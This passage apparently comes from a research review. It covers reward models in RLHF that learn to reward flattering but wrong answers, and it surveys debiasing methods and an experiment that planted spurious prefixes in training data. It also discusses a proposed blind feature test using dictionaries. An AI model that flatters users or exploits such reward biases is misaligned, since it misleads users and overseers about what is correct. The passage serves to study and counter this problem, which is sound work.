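Most work that deals directly with flattery changes how the reward model learns instead of inspecting a finished one. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) trains an encoder to separate variables that carry a bias from those that don't, then trains the reward model on the second group alone. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* also splits the representation in two. It reports that planting a spurious prefix in the training data reduced a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4% on familiar test data and 5.8% on unfamiliar data, but reduced the accuracy of the paper's own model much less.

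*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* tests whether a reward model can avoid favoring answers that are flattering but wrong. The standard model was usually the least accurate on ordinary examples, particularly when much of its training data contained the flattering cue. These experiments confirm that reward models can learn to reward flattery. They also provide a baseline for SHIFT, because a team that already suspects flattery could retrain with one of the methods tested, without a dictionary.

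None of these projects runs the blind test proposed earlier, in which judges read an unlabeled list of features from a classifier whose training data never separates correctness from agreement with the user. Running it on a reward model would also require a suitable dictionary. A public dictionary for the original language model might not be enough, because fine-tuning on preferences can change the activations and may strengthen concepts that were previously too weak to have a feature in the dictionary.
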